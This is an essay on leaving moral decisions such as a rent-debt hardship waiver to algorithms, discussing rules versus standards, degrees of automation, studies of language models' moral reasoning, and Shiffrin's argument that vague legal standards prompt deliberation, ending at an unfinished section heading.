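# Leaving Moral Decisions to Algorithms, and What Automation Does to Human Moral Deliberation

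## What it means to leave a moral decision to an algorithm

Automated moral decision-making means using a computational procedure to settle, wholly or partly, how someone ought to be treated. Kidney exchanges use software to match donors with patients, and German law lets tax offices issue some decisions without an official looking at the file. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far the practice should go, and they often use the same words for different things.

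An invented case helps define the terms. An official in a city housing office must decide whether to cancel the debt of a tenant who owes 1,400 euros in back rent. The tenant was out of work for four months, has since found a job at lower pay, and supports his mother. The office may cancel a debt for hardship, so the official must judge whether the tenant's hardship justifies it.

She can look up what he owes, but not whether cancelling it would be fair to him, or to neighbours who went without things to pay on time. Moral deliberation is thinking about how people ought to be treated, alone or with others, in order to decide what to do. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin uses the term in nearly this sense in *Inducing Moral Deliberation* (2010), a defence of laws that make people think, and extends it to conversations, juries and political debate. Her subject is law, so anyone else who applies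 her argument to software has to defend that step.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* counts any issue of right and wrong, or of virtue and vice, as a moral question. It leaves rules and principles out of the definition because many philosophers hold that moral considerations resist codification. This omission is useful here because defining moral deliberation as applying rules would settle in advance that a machine can do it.

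A decision has moral weight when it affects someone's important interests and nobody can make it well without judging what is right or fair. The waiver meets both conditions. Choosing a driving route normally meets neither, and Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, lists it among the choices people happily leave to AI. Whether the tenant's last payment arrived matters a great deal to him, but it can be checked in a bank record, so it fails the second condition. Conitzer also gives the borderline case of whether to show a particular person a potentially sensitive advertisement. One such choice does little harm, but a system that makes it for millions of people can do a lot, and it is unclear whether each choice has moral weight or only the policy behind them all.

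### Rules and standards

The housing office could write its waiver policy as a rule or as a standard. "Rent arrears under 500 euros are waived" is a rule, because it fixes the response once stated facts are present. "Waive where repayment would be unreasonable" is a standard, because the official has to interpret the evaluative term "unreasonable". Our tenant owes 1,400 euros, so he gets nothing under the rule, and his mother and his lost job are irrelevant. An official applying the standard would mainly have to consider those two circumstances. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it.

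Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, treats rules and standards as the ends of a spectrum and shows how a law can move along it. His example of a standard is a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. If a court finds that an apartment without heating fails the test, and later courts treat that finding as decisive, the standard now contains a small rule. With enough such findings, it becomes nearly a pure rule. A speed limit becomes more like a standard when judges keep excusing drivers who break it. Shiffrin adds that rules do not always stop people from thinking.

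American benefits policy uses both rules and standards. When the Social Security Administration has paid someone too much, a person who was not at fault may ask to keep the money on several grounds (Social Security Administration, 2024). One is that the sum is too small to be worth pursuing, and the Social Security Administration's *Administrative Waiver Tolerance for Overpayments $2,000 or Less* (2025) sets that limit at $2,000. The limit exists because the agency wants to spend less on recovery than it expects to get back, not because of the claimant's circumstances. Another ground is that recovery would be "against equity and good conscience". This is a standard, although the Social Security Administration's *Against Equity and Good Conscience* (2024) makes it partly rule-like by naming situations that qualify, such as when a person relied on the payment and ended up worse off.

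### What an algorithm takes in and puts out

*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses "algorithm" in its widest sense, covering sets of well-defined rules and processes that change by learning from data. Both turn an input into an output. The housing office might consider three kinds of algorithm.

A fixed scoring formula turns a few listed facts into a number. Say the office gives two points for each month without work and three for each dependant, and cancels the debt at ten points or more. Our tenant scores 11 and gets his waiver. With three months out of work, he would have scored 9 and been refused. People chose every weight, and anyone can redo the sum by hand.

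A trained predictor takes in similar facts, but a training procedure sets its weights by fitting them to past cases. It might estimate a 30 per cent chance that the tenant will repay within two years. This forecast does not settle whether to make him pay, so somebody has to decide how to use it in that decision.

A language model takes in text, such as the tenant's letter and the office's guidance, and produces text. The output can contain a verdict and reasons for it, so it looks much more like deliberation than a number does.

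Korobkin's spectrum suggests that an office using the scoring formula to apply "unreasonable" has turned its standard into a rule, even if the policy's wording has not changed. The predictor is harder to place on the spectrum. Its weights are as fixed as a rule's terms, but the tenant cannot read them to work out in advance where he stands, which is the usual complaint against standards.

### Four degrees of delegation

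Delegation means giving a system some or all of a decision. Engineers have long treated it as a matter of degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and warns that automation changes what people do as well as taking work from them. The associated scale has ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and acts on its own. Working systems may need fewer. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found only five of the ten in the data-analysis tools it covered. Four levels are enough for the waiver. Here, saying that a system "decides" means only that its output takes effect, not that it has a mind.

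At the lowest degree of delegation, the system supplies facts. It puts the rent ledger and the employment record on one page, and the official does all the weighing. At the next degree, the system also recommends "waive" or "refuse" on that page, and she either follows the recommendation or overrides it.

At the third degree, the system decides unless a person objects. A refusal letter goes out on Friday if nobody has stopped it, so the official now approves it by not objecting, whereas she used to have to sign it. The effect of this arrangement depends largely on how hard it is to object. Conitzer suggests that the system could be set up so that only a supermajority of human judges can overrule it, because easy overruling would remove the benefit of a settled policy. At the fourth degree, the system decides alone. The letter goes out, and a person reads the file only if the tenant complains.

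German administrative law ties this last degree to something close to the difference between rules and standards. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The provision on broadcasting-fee notices in Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* contains the same limit on discretion and judgement. A 500-euro rule could pass that test, but not a waiver that left the official discretion over hardship. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that tax and social law are looser, however, and let the authority fully automate a decision so long as nothing in the individual case calls for an official.

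The four degrees describe formal authority, but a system's real influence can be greater. In Conitzer's example of a kidney exchange, the software could propose some feasible matchings and let a committee choose. But the number of feasible matchings grows exponentially, so the software must decide which few the committee sees, and without some moral reasoning of its own, there is no guarantee that a good one is among them. The waiver has only two options, so nobody needs help listing them, but the system can still influence the decision through the facts it presents. A page that shows the debt and the new salary but leaves out the mother makes a refusal much more likely, even though it makes no formal recommendation.

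The official's presence is therefore weak evidence about who is deciding. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) allows for either the person or the AI to make the decision while the other contributes. If she signs whatever the system suggests, its output has displaced her own moral reasoning.

### Outcome, reasoning and answerability

Even if the tenant gets his waiver, one can still ask whether that was the right outcome, whether someone reasoned their way to it, and whether someone is accountable for it. Being accountable means owing the tenant an explanation, taking the blame if the explanation is bad, and having the power to correct a mistake. People who argue about automation often treat an answer to one of these questions, usually the one about outcomes, as an answer to the others.

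Suppose a predictor is trained on ten years of careful officials' decisions about tenants, and in 98 of 100 new files it gives the verdict they would have given. If those officials were generally right, most of its decisions will be right too. But when it decides a tenant's case, nobody has thought about him. Its weights record regularities in old files, and it may rely on his postcode where the officials considered illness. If he is one of the few it wrongly refuses, the official can point to the score, the office to the vendor, and the vendor to the data. The office could fix this lack of accountability by making one person answerable for every refusal, but still nobody would have reasoned about his case.

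These questions can also have different answers when a person decides. An official can deliberate conscientiously, sign her name and still be wrong. A clerk who applies the 500-euro rule does not deliberate about the tenant, although the council that chose the figure presumably did deliberate and can defend it. So human decisions can also be made without reasoning at the desk. The important questions are whether the reasoning took place somewhere else, and whether it could have taken account of a man in this tenant's position.

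Researchers who study language models also distinguish outcomes from reasoning. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues separated moral performance, or producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, or producing them based on the considerations that matter. Co-author Joshua May told the UAB Reporter (2026) that a system can "perform well but not understand". *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a resulting worry, the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Answerability requires more than moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the term moral agency for the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct.

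Whether current language models reason morally is in dispute. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could shift a model's answers, though the labels would make no difference to someone weighing the cases. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that several models were worse than people at picking out moral features among irrelevant details. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, reports that nearly all of them used the language of mature moral reasoning, but some chose actions that did not fit their justifications.

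In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think pessimists about LLMs' moral reasoning have overstated their case. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes listing what a good analysis should consider. Earlier tests scored models' free-form answers against these schemes. Zhu and Lazar had the models write marking schemes themselves, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, three leading models' schemes captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' content, whereas their free-form answers had scored 68.2 to 71.9 per cent.

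This is good evidence that the models can list what matters, but weaker evidence that they can weigh it. Much smaller models captured 81 to 86 per cent on the same test, although their free-form answers scored below 60, so listing considerations seems to take little capability. Zhu and Lazar distinguish having the knowledge from organising it into a reasonable answer, and the official's difficulty is mostly with organising it. The reasoning question is best left open for language models, but no score on a test of this sort would resolve the problem of answerability, because it would not give the tenant anyone to hold to account.

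### The moral choices designers make

Even when an official deliberates very little, the people who designed the system have already made moral choices, perhaps without noticing. The first is the choice of target, the quantity that the system predicts or maximises. In kidney exchange the obvious target is the number of transplants, but Awad and colleagues point out that several matchings can reach the same maximum and give the kidneys to different people. Choosing among them by favouring patients in better general health may sound reasonable, but it works against poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses because they are poor.

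The housing office would face the same problem if it chose to predict repayment. The system would predict that a tenant who would turn off his heating to pay his rent will repay, and so would refuse him because he is conscientious. The standard is whether he could repay without unreasonable sacrifice, which no ledger records.

The data bring in further judgments. Files on past waivers cover only tenants who applied, so they leave out those who never heard of the scheme. If earlier officials were harder on some groups than on others, a predictor trained to match their decisions will learn to be harder on those groups too.

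The office also needs a threshold, the score at which it cancels the debt. Suppose the system estimates a probability p that a tenant's hardship is serious enough to deserve a waiver, and the office considers refusing a deserving tenant k times as bad as cancelling an undeserving tenant's debt. If a wrongful waiver counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 1 − p from waiving and kp from refusing. Waiving is therefore better when 1 − p is less than kp, or when p is greater than 1/(1 + k). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2 and more tenants receive waivers.

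The choice of k expresses a view about how much a tenant's hardship matters relative to the office's income, and the data don't determine it. A programmer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 because that is the software's default has adopted such a view without thinking about it. Awad and colleagues see an opportunity here, because writing a procedure down can force policymakers to commit to a consistent answer. This is better than leaving the trade-off to each official's unstated habits, provided the people who set the number understand the trade-off they are making. But they still set it once, for tenants in general, before our tenant has written his letter.

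## Shiffrin's case for making people deliberate

Shiffrin argues that the vagueness of a legal standard is often valuable in itself, because it makes people think about how they ought to treat each other. Lawyers usually treat that vagueness as a drawback they accept for the sake of flexibility. A court can apply the word "reasonable" to circumstances that no legislator foresaw, but people who want to obey the law cannot tell in advance exactly what it requires. If Shiffrin is right, an office that replaces a standard with precise instructions may lose the deliberation that the standard prompted, even when every instruction is correct, though this conclusion is an inference from her essay.

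Imagine a landlord drafting a lease who wants to charge tenants a late fee. If the law caps late fees at 5 per cent of the rent, he looks up the cap and writes "5 per cent". Suppose instead that courts refuse to enforce "unconscionable" terms, as they do under the American doctrine of unconscionability. He can copy a fee like his that courts have already approved, but if his fee is new in some way, he has to ask whether he is driving a hard bargain or exploiting people who have nowhere else to live.

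Shiffrin builds her case on vague legal standards such as "good faith" and "due care". Their wording does not settle how they apply to a new situation, and sometimes precedent does not either. A person who wants to comply, whether out of conscience or to avoid a lawsuit, then has to work out what the standard requires by thinking about what is fair, what the other party knows and what he would object to. Shiffrin holds that this thinking is good for the person who does it, for the people she deals with and for political life, so the vagueness that prompts it can be a virtue.

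The argument assumes that people know the standard and are trying to follow it. Shiffrin considers this assumption fair because critics who complain that standards give too little notice also have in mind a citizen who has read the standard and finds it puzzling. She contrasts her view with that of the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who defended some vague provisions by arguing that they work best when the public cannot see through them. She also allows that deliberating about an evaluative term can take a long time, include conversations and mistakes, and affect conduct only slowly.

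Shiffrin claims that, in suitable settings, people tend to deliberate more under an open-ended standard than under clear guidelines. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, and the rest of her case depends on it. She does not claim that rules prevent thought. California's limit for drivers, a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent, is precise, but few drivers can measure their own level, so they fall back on questions such as whether they have waited a reasonable time since their last drink.

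### What people gain by deliberating

People who think about what fairness requires will probably treat each other more fairly. Shiffrin accepts this instrumental benefit but puts more weight on what she calls constitutive benefits, where the thinking is itself part of something good.

One of these is respectful attention. The landlord who copies the 5 per cent cap may treat his tenants well without thinking about them, but to ask whether his fee is exploitative, he has to picture what it would do to someone whose wages arrive late. Shiffrin says that respecting a person sometimes means staying outside her boundaries, but in many cases it means noticing her needs and responding to them as needs. If this is right, greater accuracy alone cannot make up for the missing attention, because attention is not only a way of getting the right answer.

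Deliberation also maintains moral agency, which Shiffrin compares to a muscle that weakens without exercise. Writers on technology call this loss moral deskilling. Practice matters because situations change. A landlord who knows only the cap on late fees can't use that knowledge to judge a new charge, such as a fee for using the building's laundry app. He also needs to understand why the cap was a good idea and how his tenants live. Shiffrin supports the comparison with philosophical work on moral development, but offers no measurements of how quickly adults' judgment declines or how much practice would preserve it.

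The remaining benefit is democratic. A standard usually indicates part of its purpose, so people who interpret it learn what the law is for. Shiffrin says citizens write "the first draft" of legal interpretation. Judges make the final decision, but citizens' interpretations influence them, especially where the law refers to community practice or to what a reasonable person would do. Legislatures sometimes choose a standard because they want its meaning to develop through use, which Shiffrin describes as returning some authority to citizens.

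Shiffrin's best example is American workplace law, which requires employers to protect staff from a "hostile" atmosphere. An employee who objects to a colleague's jokes can use that word to make him take the objection seriously. The two may then argue about when candour becomes gratuitous, or which sorts of humour are compatible with treating people as equals. Shiffrin admits that such conversations can be maddening and that few workplaces conduct them well. She expects them to change people's awareness only partly, and over years. Jurors go through something similar, but more intensely, because they have to reach agreement, which is hard without understanding why the others disagree.

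Like Shiffrin, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron welcomes words such as "inhuman" and "degrading" in law because they provoke moral argument. But he thinks people applying them should consult a moral sense that the community already shares, while Shiffrin thinks they should find out what the community believes and also ask whether it is right. Although Shiffrin does not make the connection, this difference affects how much software could help. People could in principle use a survey, or a model trained on past judgments, to find out the shared view. On Waldron's account, the result might largely answer the question, but on Shiffrin's, they would still have to decide whether the shared view was correct.

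Shiffrin writes mainly about people who apply a standard to their own conduct, as the landlord does, and she notes that other scholars had already discussed how standards make judges deliberate. The housing official, by contrast, applies a standard to someone else's debt. Two of the benefits seem to carry over to the official's case, since the tenant receives her attention and she keeps her judgment in practice. The democratic benefit carries over less well. If she decides on his waiver in private and sends him one line, nobody else learns anything about what hardship means. It would carry over better if the tenant could argue his case and the office published its reasons.

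### Streets without signs

Traffic law is the standard illustration of why people need rules. Drivers all need to keep to the same side of the road, though it hardly matters which, and a clear rule spares them from negotiating with each oncoming car. Shiffrin accepts this but disputes the further idea that more traffic rules always make roads safer.

Shiffrin's evidence comes from Shared Space, a street design movement founded by Hans Monderman. Its designers removed signs and road markings, and in some places also kerbs, bicycle lanes and traffic lights. They reasoned that drivers obey signs by rote, feel safe because they have obeyed, and stop watching the road. Without signs, a driver approaching a junction has to look at cyclists and work out what they are about to do. Monderman also thought the usual rules did moral damage: "We're losing our capacity for socially responsible behavior."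 According to the reports she cites, traffic slowed and accidents became less severe in European villages that tried this, and busier places, including parts of London, had similar results.

Drivers in these streets still have a legal duty to drive safely, and Shiffrin thinks they carry it out more thoughtfully with fewer specific signals around them. She does not conclude that less law is better, and she would not want a city to remove lights from junctions at random, since people need some cue about which skills to use.

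The evidence dates from 2005 to 2009, and much of it comes from the movement's supporters, including an evaluation that the Shared Space Institute published in 2009. It reasonably supports the claim that some streets worked well with fewer signs. But early results cannot show whether drivers stay alert once they are used to a street without markings, and a fall in accidents could be partly due to nervous pedestrians taking another route.

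Shiffrin calls the example only partly illustrative, for a different reason. Drivers in a Shared Space street think harder, which makes the street safer, but it does not deepen their characters or give them a richer idea of what good driving is. So even if every scheme succeeded, that would support only the part of her argument that says uncertainty can make people pay attention. She also needs the claim that uncertainty about a moral term makes people think morally. One difference that could matter is that a driver who misjudges a junction finds out at once, whereas a landlord who misjudges his late fee may hear nothing about it for years.

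### Prediction, freedom of thought and fairness

A sceptic may doubt that standards produce moral thinking, since the landlord could ignore the question of exploitation and ask his lawyer what a court would do. Shiffrin replies that someone who asks only this is not really trying to comply with the law. He resembles what the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called the "bad man", who cares about law only as a way to predict what will happen to him. She adds that predicting how a conscientious judge will apply "unconscionable" often involves working out what is unconscionable, particularly when people disagree about it. And jurors and judges who must decide whether a driver took reasonable care have to answer the question themselves, because there is nobody else whose decision they could predict.

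Shiffrin further replies in a footnote that if everyone responded to a standard by guessing what everyone else thought, the standard would have no determinate content, because nobody would be making the judgment that the others were trying to guess.

The weakest of these replies is the claim that prediction usually requires moral thought. That may well be true for a lawyer who has read a dozen cases and must reason by analogy, but someone who can consult a statistical model of thousands of verdicts need not think morally to predict the next one. A landlord given a micro-directive, a machine-generated instruction telling him what to charge a particular tenant, would not even have to predict. Shiffrin's point about jurors holds up better, and the housing official is in much the same position as a juror, because her office asks for her own judgment about the tenant rather than a guess at someone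 else's.

Another objection is that even if standards make people think, the state has no business doing so. Liberal states educate children, but they do not send adults to compulsory ethics classes. Shiffrin answers that a democracy depends on citizens with working moral judgment, so it may support that judgment if it does so in the right way. A standard exercises abilities that citizens need without dictating their conclusions. It also need not insult anyone. She contrasts standards with the compulsory flag salute in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) and the compulsory "Live Free or Die" licence plates in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), where people had to recite or display a fixed message whether or not they had thought about it.

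Courts enforce standards, so a person who reaches the wrong answer can still lose money or worse. Shiffrin responds that a standard usually permits several ways of complying, and that the person can explain her reasoning to a judge or jury, who may accept it. Anyone who dislikes the risk can choose a safe option, such as a lease clause that courts have already upheld. This makes the practice less coercive but also reduces its benefit, because people who always use the approved clause don't deliberate, and most of the deliberating is left to those who try something new.

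The most serious objection is about fairness. A standard that works by withholding a precise answer works by depriving people of notice, and it lets officials treat similar cases differently. Shiffrin discusses penalties and prohibitions separately because she thinks the objection is much stronger for prohibitions.

On penalties, Shiffrin criticizes a line of Supreme Court decisions on punitive damages, the sums that courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court held that these should typically stay within four times the actual damage and should not exceed nine times except in unusual cases. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), Justice Souter wrote that even Holmes's bad man should be able to see what he stands to lose. Shiffrin argues that if the conduct is a real wrong, the state is not selling permission to do it, and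 the wrongdoer has no right to know in advance how much he would have to pay. He is entitled to a penalty that is fair and not excessive, and to enough warning that he can avoid doing wrong.

Shiffrin's case is harder to make for prohibitions, because someone who asks for precision may sincerely want to comply. She answers that a standard does specify what is forbidden, but people can apply it only by using their own moral judgment or borrowing someone else's. Everyone has to do this every day to act morally. She concedes that a citizen and a judge can reasonably disagree, and suggests that an honest, reasonable mistake should perhaps affect the punishment.

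Shiffrin thinks the injustice of unequal treatment depends on its cause. Treating like cases differently on purpose is unjust, and so is a pattern of differences that follows race, class, gender or corruption. But if two juries disagree after honestly trying to reach the right decision, she doesn't consider the difference seriously unfair unless it is enormous. She cites the criminal law scholar William Stuntz, who argued that vague standards could make American criminal justice more equal because local juries could use them to resist harsh or discriminatory enforcement.

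This is harder for the tenant to accept than for an outside observer. Suppose another tenant with an identical file gets a waiver because a more generous official happened to open it. Neither official acted in bad faith, but our tenant still has to find 1,400 euros, and he cannot know that the difference was innocent. An office can distinguish honest disagreement from bias only by comparing many decisions, so Shiffrin's reply implies that somebody should compare them.

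### When a prompt to think becomes an insult or a trap

Shiffrin uses two Supreme Court cases to show how laws that make people think can go wrong. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that, as she describes it, required women seeking an abortion to review material on pregnancy, childbirth and foetal development and then wait 24 hours. The state presented this as ensuring informed consent.

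Shiffrin finds the timing insulting because the law implied that women who had already made up their minds had not thought properly. Women who chose to give birth did not have to study the risks of childbirth or the difficulties of raising a child. The delay also burdened women who had to travel far, take time off work or keep the procedure private. A state that wanted serious deliberation, she says, could have provided thorough sex education at school, or a balanced account of the options when a woman learned she was pregnant. She suspects that the law's purpose was to discourage abortion.

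Shiffrin does not object to every pause for thought. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule, people who buy something from a door-to-door seller have three business days to cancel. These buyers did not seek out the sale and may know little about the product. They do not have to wait before buying, and if they are content, they do not have to do anything afterwards.

*Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) is a harder case for Shiffrin. Missouri kept a patient in a persistent vegetative state on life support unless clear and convincing evidence, more than a probability, showed that she would have wanted it to stop. A defender could say that the law encouraged people to think about the end of their lives and write down their wishes.

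On that reading, the law resembles what contract lawyers call a penalty default, a rule that parties dislike enough to negotiate their way out of. American sales law, for example, fills in a missing price but not a missing quantity, so traders who want an enforceable contract have to state how much they are selling. The threat of a bad outcome makes them talk, mostly about their own interests. Complying with a standard such as "good faith", by contrast, involves thinking about the other party.

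Shiffrin considers the Missouri law less insulting than the one in *Casey* because it did not interrupt anyone's decision, and because doctors do need to know what a patient would have wanted. But many people cannot bear to think about their own deaths, and others doubt that they can predict what they would want. She reports that her students argue about *Cruzan* every time she teaches it, and that she has even handed out living-will forms in class, yet the share of students who have completed one is no larger by the end of term. She admits that this evidence may be only anecdotal, but she also cites studies of seriously ill patients who lacked such documents. She concludes that the state should not use severe consequences to force deliberation on subjects that people predictably avoid, since the law would then punish them for a common weakness, which she calls setting a trap.

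A hardship policy could unintentionally set the same trap. If the housing office cancelled debts only for tenants who wrote a clear and persuasive account of their troubles, it could say it was inviting them to reflect on their circumstances. But the tenants in the worst trouble would often be the least able to write such an account.

### Where Shiffrin prefers rules

Concern about predictable weakness also leads Shiffrin to prefer rules in some areas, and the age of sexual consent is her clearest example. A law that forbade sex with anyone "insufficiently mature" would require people to assess maturity when desire and wishful thinking distort their judgment. Many of those at risk of breaking it are young themselves, and a mistake can gravely harm both people. A fixed age is safer, even though it will sometimes forbid a harmless relationship.

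Shiffrin is less worried about the standard in self-defence, which requires that force was "necessary". There the law already clearly forbids violence, and the standard applies afterwards to excuse some people who used it. The hardship waiver has the same structure, because the lease states what the tenant owes and when, and "unreasonable" matters only when he asks the office to let him off. So the waiver policy's vagueness does not lead him to break a rule he could have kept, although it may still leave him unsure whether to apply.

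Shiffrin also favours rules where officials have abused their discretion, or are likely to. A precise rule limits what an overzealous prosecutor can do, and adopting one can signal that a government means to change. She cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer on South Africa's constitution, whose drafters wrote detailed provisions because they were reluctant to trust many of the same police officers, prosecutors and judges who had served under apartheid.

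Another reason is that if people worry that a vague law might apply to them, some will give up conduct that is lawful and valuable. The usual example is speech, and American courts can strike down laws that restrict it too vaguely.

Finally, she thinks people may need rules while moral expectations are changing. When sexual harassment law was new, many people had grown up with habits that kept them from seeing what was wrong with their behaviour, so a bare instruction not to create a hostile workplace might have meant little to them. Specific prohibitions or worked examples could teach them what to look for. As they came to understand the reason for the examples, they could rely on the general idea instead. Strictly enforced rules can also help where people have stopped cooperating because they no longer trust each other to reciprocate.

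These exceptions are broad. A housing office with a record of refusing one ethnic group would meet the condition about abused discretion, and one whose tenants were too frightened to apply would meet the condition about fear. Shiffrin says that a democracy does not need a population "as neurotic as Woody Allen", and her essay gives no general presumption in favour of standards. Her essay suggests questions about the waiver that the office would have to answer from its own records, such as whether officials have misused their discretion and whether tenants understand what "unreasonable" means.

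### Do standards make people deliberate?

The legal scholar Brian Sheppard answered Shiffrin in the same journal. In *Calculating the Standard Error*, he argues that people's responses to a legal norm depend partly on whether it is a rule or a standard, but also on the kind of norm it is and whether it conflicts with another norm they accept. When the two conflict, a rule may prompt more moral deliberation than a standard would. After reviewing the empirical research, he recommends that Shiffrin scale back her claim.

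The housing office's 500-euro rule can create this kind of conflict. Suppose a tenant owes 510 euros because she paid for her father's funeral. The rule requires her to pay, but the official thinks that, in decency, she should not have to. The official may spend the afternoon thinking about the case and about whether the rule is a good one. Under the standard, the official might have written "reasonable" and moved on, because the law would not have conflicted with her first impression.

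Sheppard offers a different account of what provokes thought, but this does not refute Shiffrin, who has already allowed that rules can provoke it. If conflict provokes more thought than vagueness does, precision does not always discourage deliberation. By extension, an exact instruction from a machine might make an official think hard when it offended her sense of fairness, and hardly at all when it seemed unobjectionable. This extension is again an inference, since Sheppard's reply concerns legal norms.

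In an earlier experiment on norms, Sheppard and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave 213 Harvard law students $10 each and let them donate any part of it to a charity that provides legal help to poor people (*Evaluating Norms*, 2010). Each student first read one of six instructions, which described giving as something the student either "ought" or was "required" to do. Each instruction also either set a minimum donation of $3 or $7 (a rule) or called for compliance with "the strictest moral principles" (a standard). Students who were required to give also learned that a monitor would check one in ten of them, and that anyone who had not complied would get no money.

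| Instruction | Average gift when students "ought" to give | Average gift when students were "required" to give |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the strictest moral principles | $6.17 | $4.56 |
| Give at least $3 | $6.05 | $5.03 |
| Give at least $7 | $6.25 | $6.85 |

When the instruction was only advice, its content made almost no difference to the average gift. Sheppard and Cushman infer that students told they ought to give relied on their own sense of how much. When the instruction was a requirement, its content mattered, and the moral standard produced the smallest average gift. Students required to be moral were also less generous than those advised to be. Of those required, 25 per cent gave the full $10 and 28 per cent gave nothing, compared with 44 per cent and 11 per cent of those advised.

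Sheppard and Cushman attribute this to crowding out, in which an outside incentive weakens a motive that people already have. They compare it with a study of Israeli day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. The result is awkward for Shiffrin because the legal standards she defends are requirements, and most of them carry penalties. She says the threat of a penalty is not meant to be what makes people deliberate. But the students who were given a moral requirement were also threatened with a penalty, as citizens usually are, and on average they gave less.

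The difference between the two moral instructions, $6.17 against $4.56, was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction. It would not have reached the usual 5 per cent threshold on a two-tailed test, although the difference in how many students gave everything or nothing did. Sheppard and Cushman also included a paragraph about the privileges of a Harvard legal education with the moral instructions but not with the $3 and $7 versions, so comparisons with those versions do not isolate the effect of the standard. No group received the money without an instruction, so it is hard to tell how much any of the wording changed what students would have done anyway.

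More important for Shiffrin's argument, the experiment measured how much people gave rather than whether they deliberated. Sheppard and Cushman state that they analysed behaviour and were agnostic about whether it showed true altruism or reason. A student could have kept all $10 after thinking carefully about her rent, or given it all away to finish quickly. Three-quarters of those who read a moral instruction gave exactly $0, $5 or $10. They may have been using a rule of thumb, but people who had deliberated could easily have chosen the same amounts.

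Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, found that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants knew nothing about the prevailing social norm, but different effects once they were told about it. Learning that others disobeyed made much more difference than learning that they obeyed. A second experiment found a similar relationship between legal ambiguity and self-interest. These findings give some support to the sceptic who thinks people respond to vague law by looking at what others do. But the experiments again measured compliance, which doesn't show whether people deliberated. A person who hears that her neighbours ignore a law might copy them unthinkingly or might start to wonder whether the law is fair.

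Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, came closer to separating obedience from doing a task well. They asked participants to edit a document and varied three things: whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether someone would review the work. This 2×2×2 design gave eight conditions. Because participants could make more or fewer edits, and of different kinds, the experiment could measure compliance separately from the quality of performance.

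Boussalis and colleagues expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance but harm performance and trust. They expected better results from combining detailed instructions with an appeal to good faith, because the details would tell people what to aim for and the appeal would strengthen their commitment. They report that detailed instructions improved performance compared with the vague standard, in a task where people needed information and guidance. This fits Shiffrin's exception for people who do not yet know what to look for, as in the early years of sexual harassment law. It is weaker evidence about her main cases, because an editor who misses an error has usually failed to notice something, while a landlord who sets an exploitative fee may know every relevant fact and still judge badly.

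These studies measured money given, compliance and quality of work, but not moral deliberation. To test Shiffrin's prediction directly, researchers would have to find out what people considered before they acted. They could give one group of officials the 500-euro rule and another the word "unreasonable", ask both to think aloud while deciding the same files, and count how often each group mentioned the tenant's circumstances. To test her claim about exercise, they would need a later stage in which both groups decided a kind of case that was new to them, without the rule.

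## When an algorithm answers the moral question first

Shiffrin wrote about the wording of laws, so applying her argument to machines requires additional steps. She says that citizens have to think about a standard's purpose because standards do not, at least at first sight, "admit of algorithmic interpretation". She seems to mean that nobody can apply them mechanically. If a system could instantly interpret "reasonable" for any situation, people would lose that reason to think about the standard's purpose.

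A landlord whose late fee matches one that courts have approved doesn't need to think about the fee, and a system with an answer for every lease would permanently put all landlords in that position. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that people who receive the answer to a question in advance will deliberate less about it. It is less certain that they would lose the benefits Shiffrin describes, because they might gain them in another way.

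*Taking Turing by Surprise* (2018), a paper on computers in morally loaded contexts, applies the comparison with exercise to machines. It borrows William James's idea of a "moral holiday", a short rest from moral effort, and warns that people who hand that effort to AI may be unable to resume it because their "moral muscles" have wasted away. The paper also acknowledges reasons to doubt that anyone can build autonomous moral agents. That doubt may not matter much here, since people can stop judging for themselves as soon as they treat a machine's output as the answer.

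How much moral deliberation people lose to an algorithm depends on what the system does. It can tell a person what to do, decide what happens to her, or make the wrong act impossible. If a dashboard shows a driver a safe speed, she can ignore it, but she has already seen it when she chooses how fast to drive. An automated fine arrives after she has made her own choice, and replaces an official's judgment of her driving. If her car cannot exceed the limit, she has no choice about speeding.

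### A command for every situation

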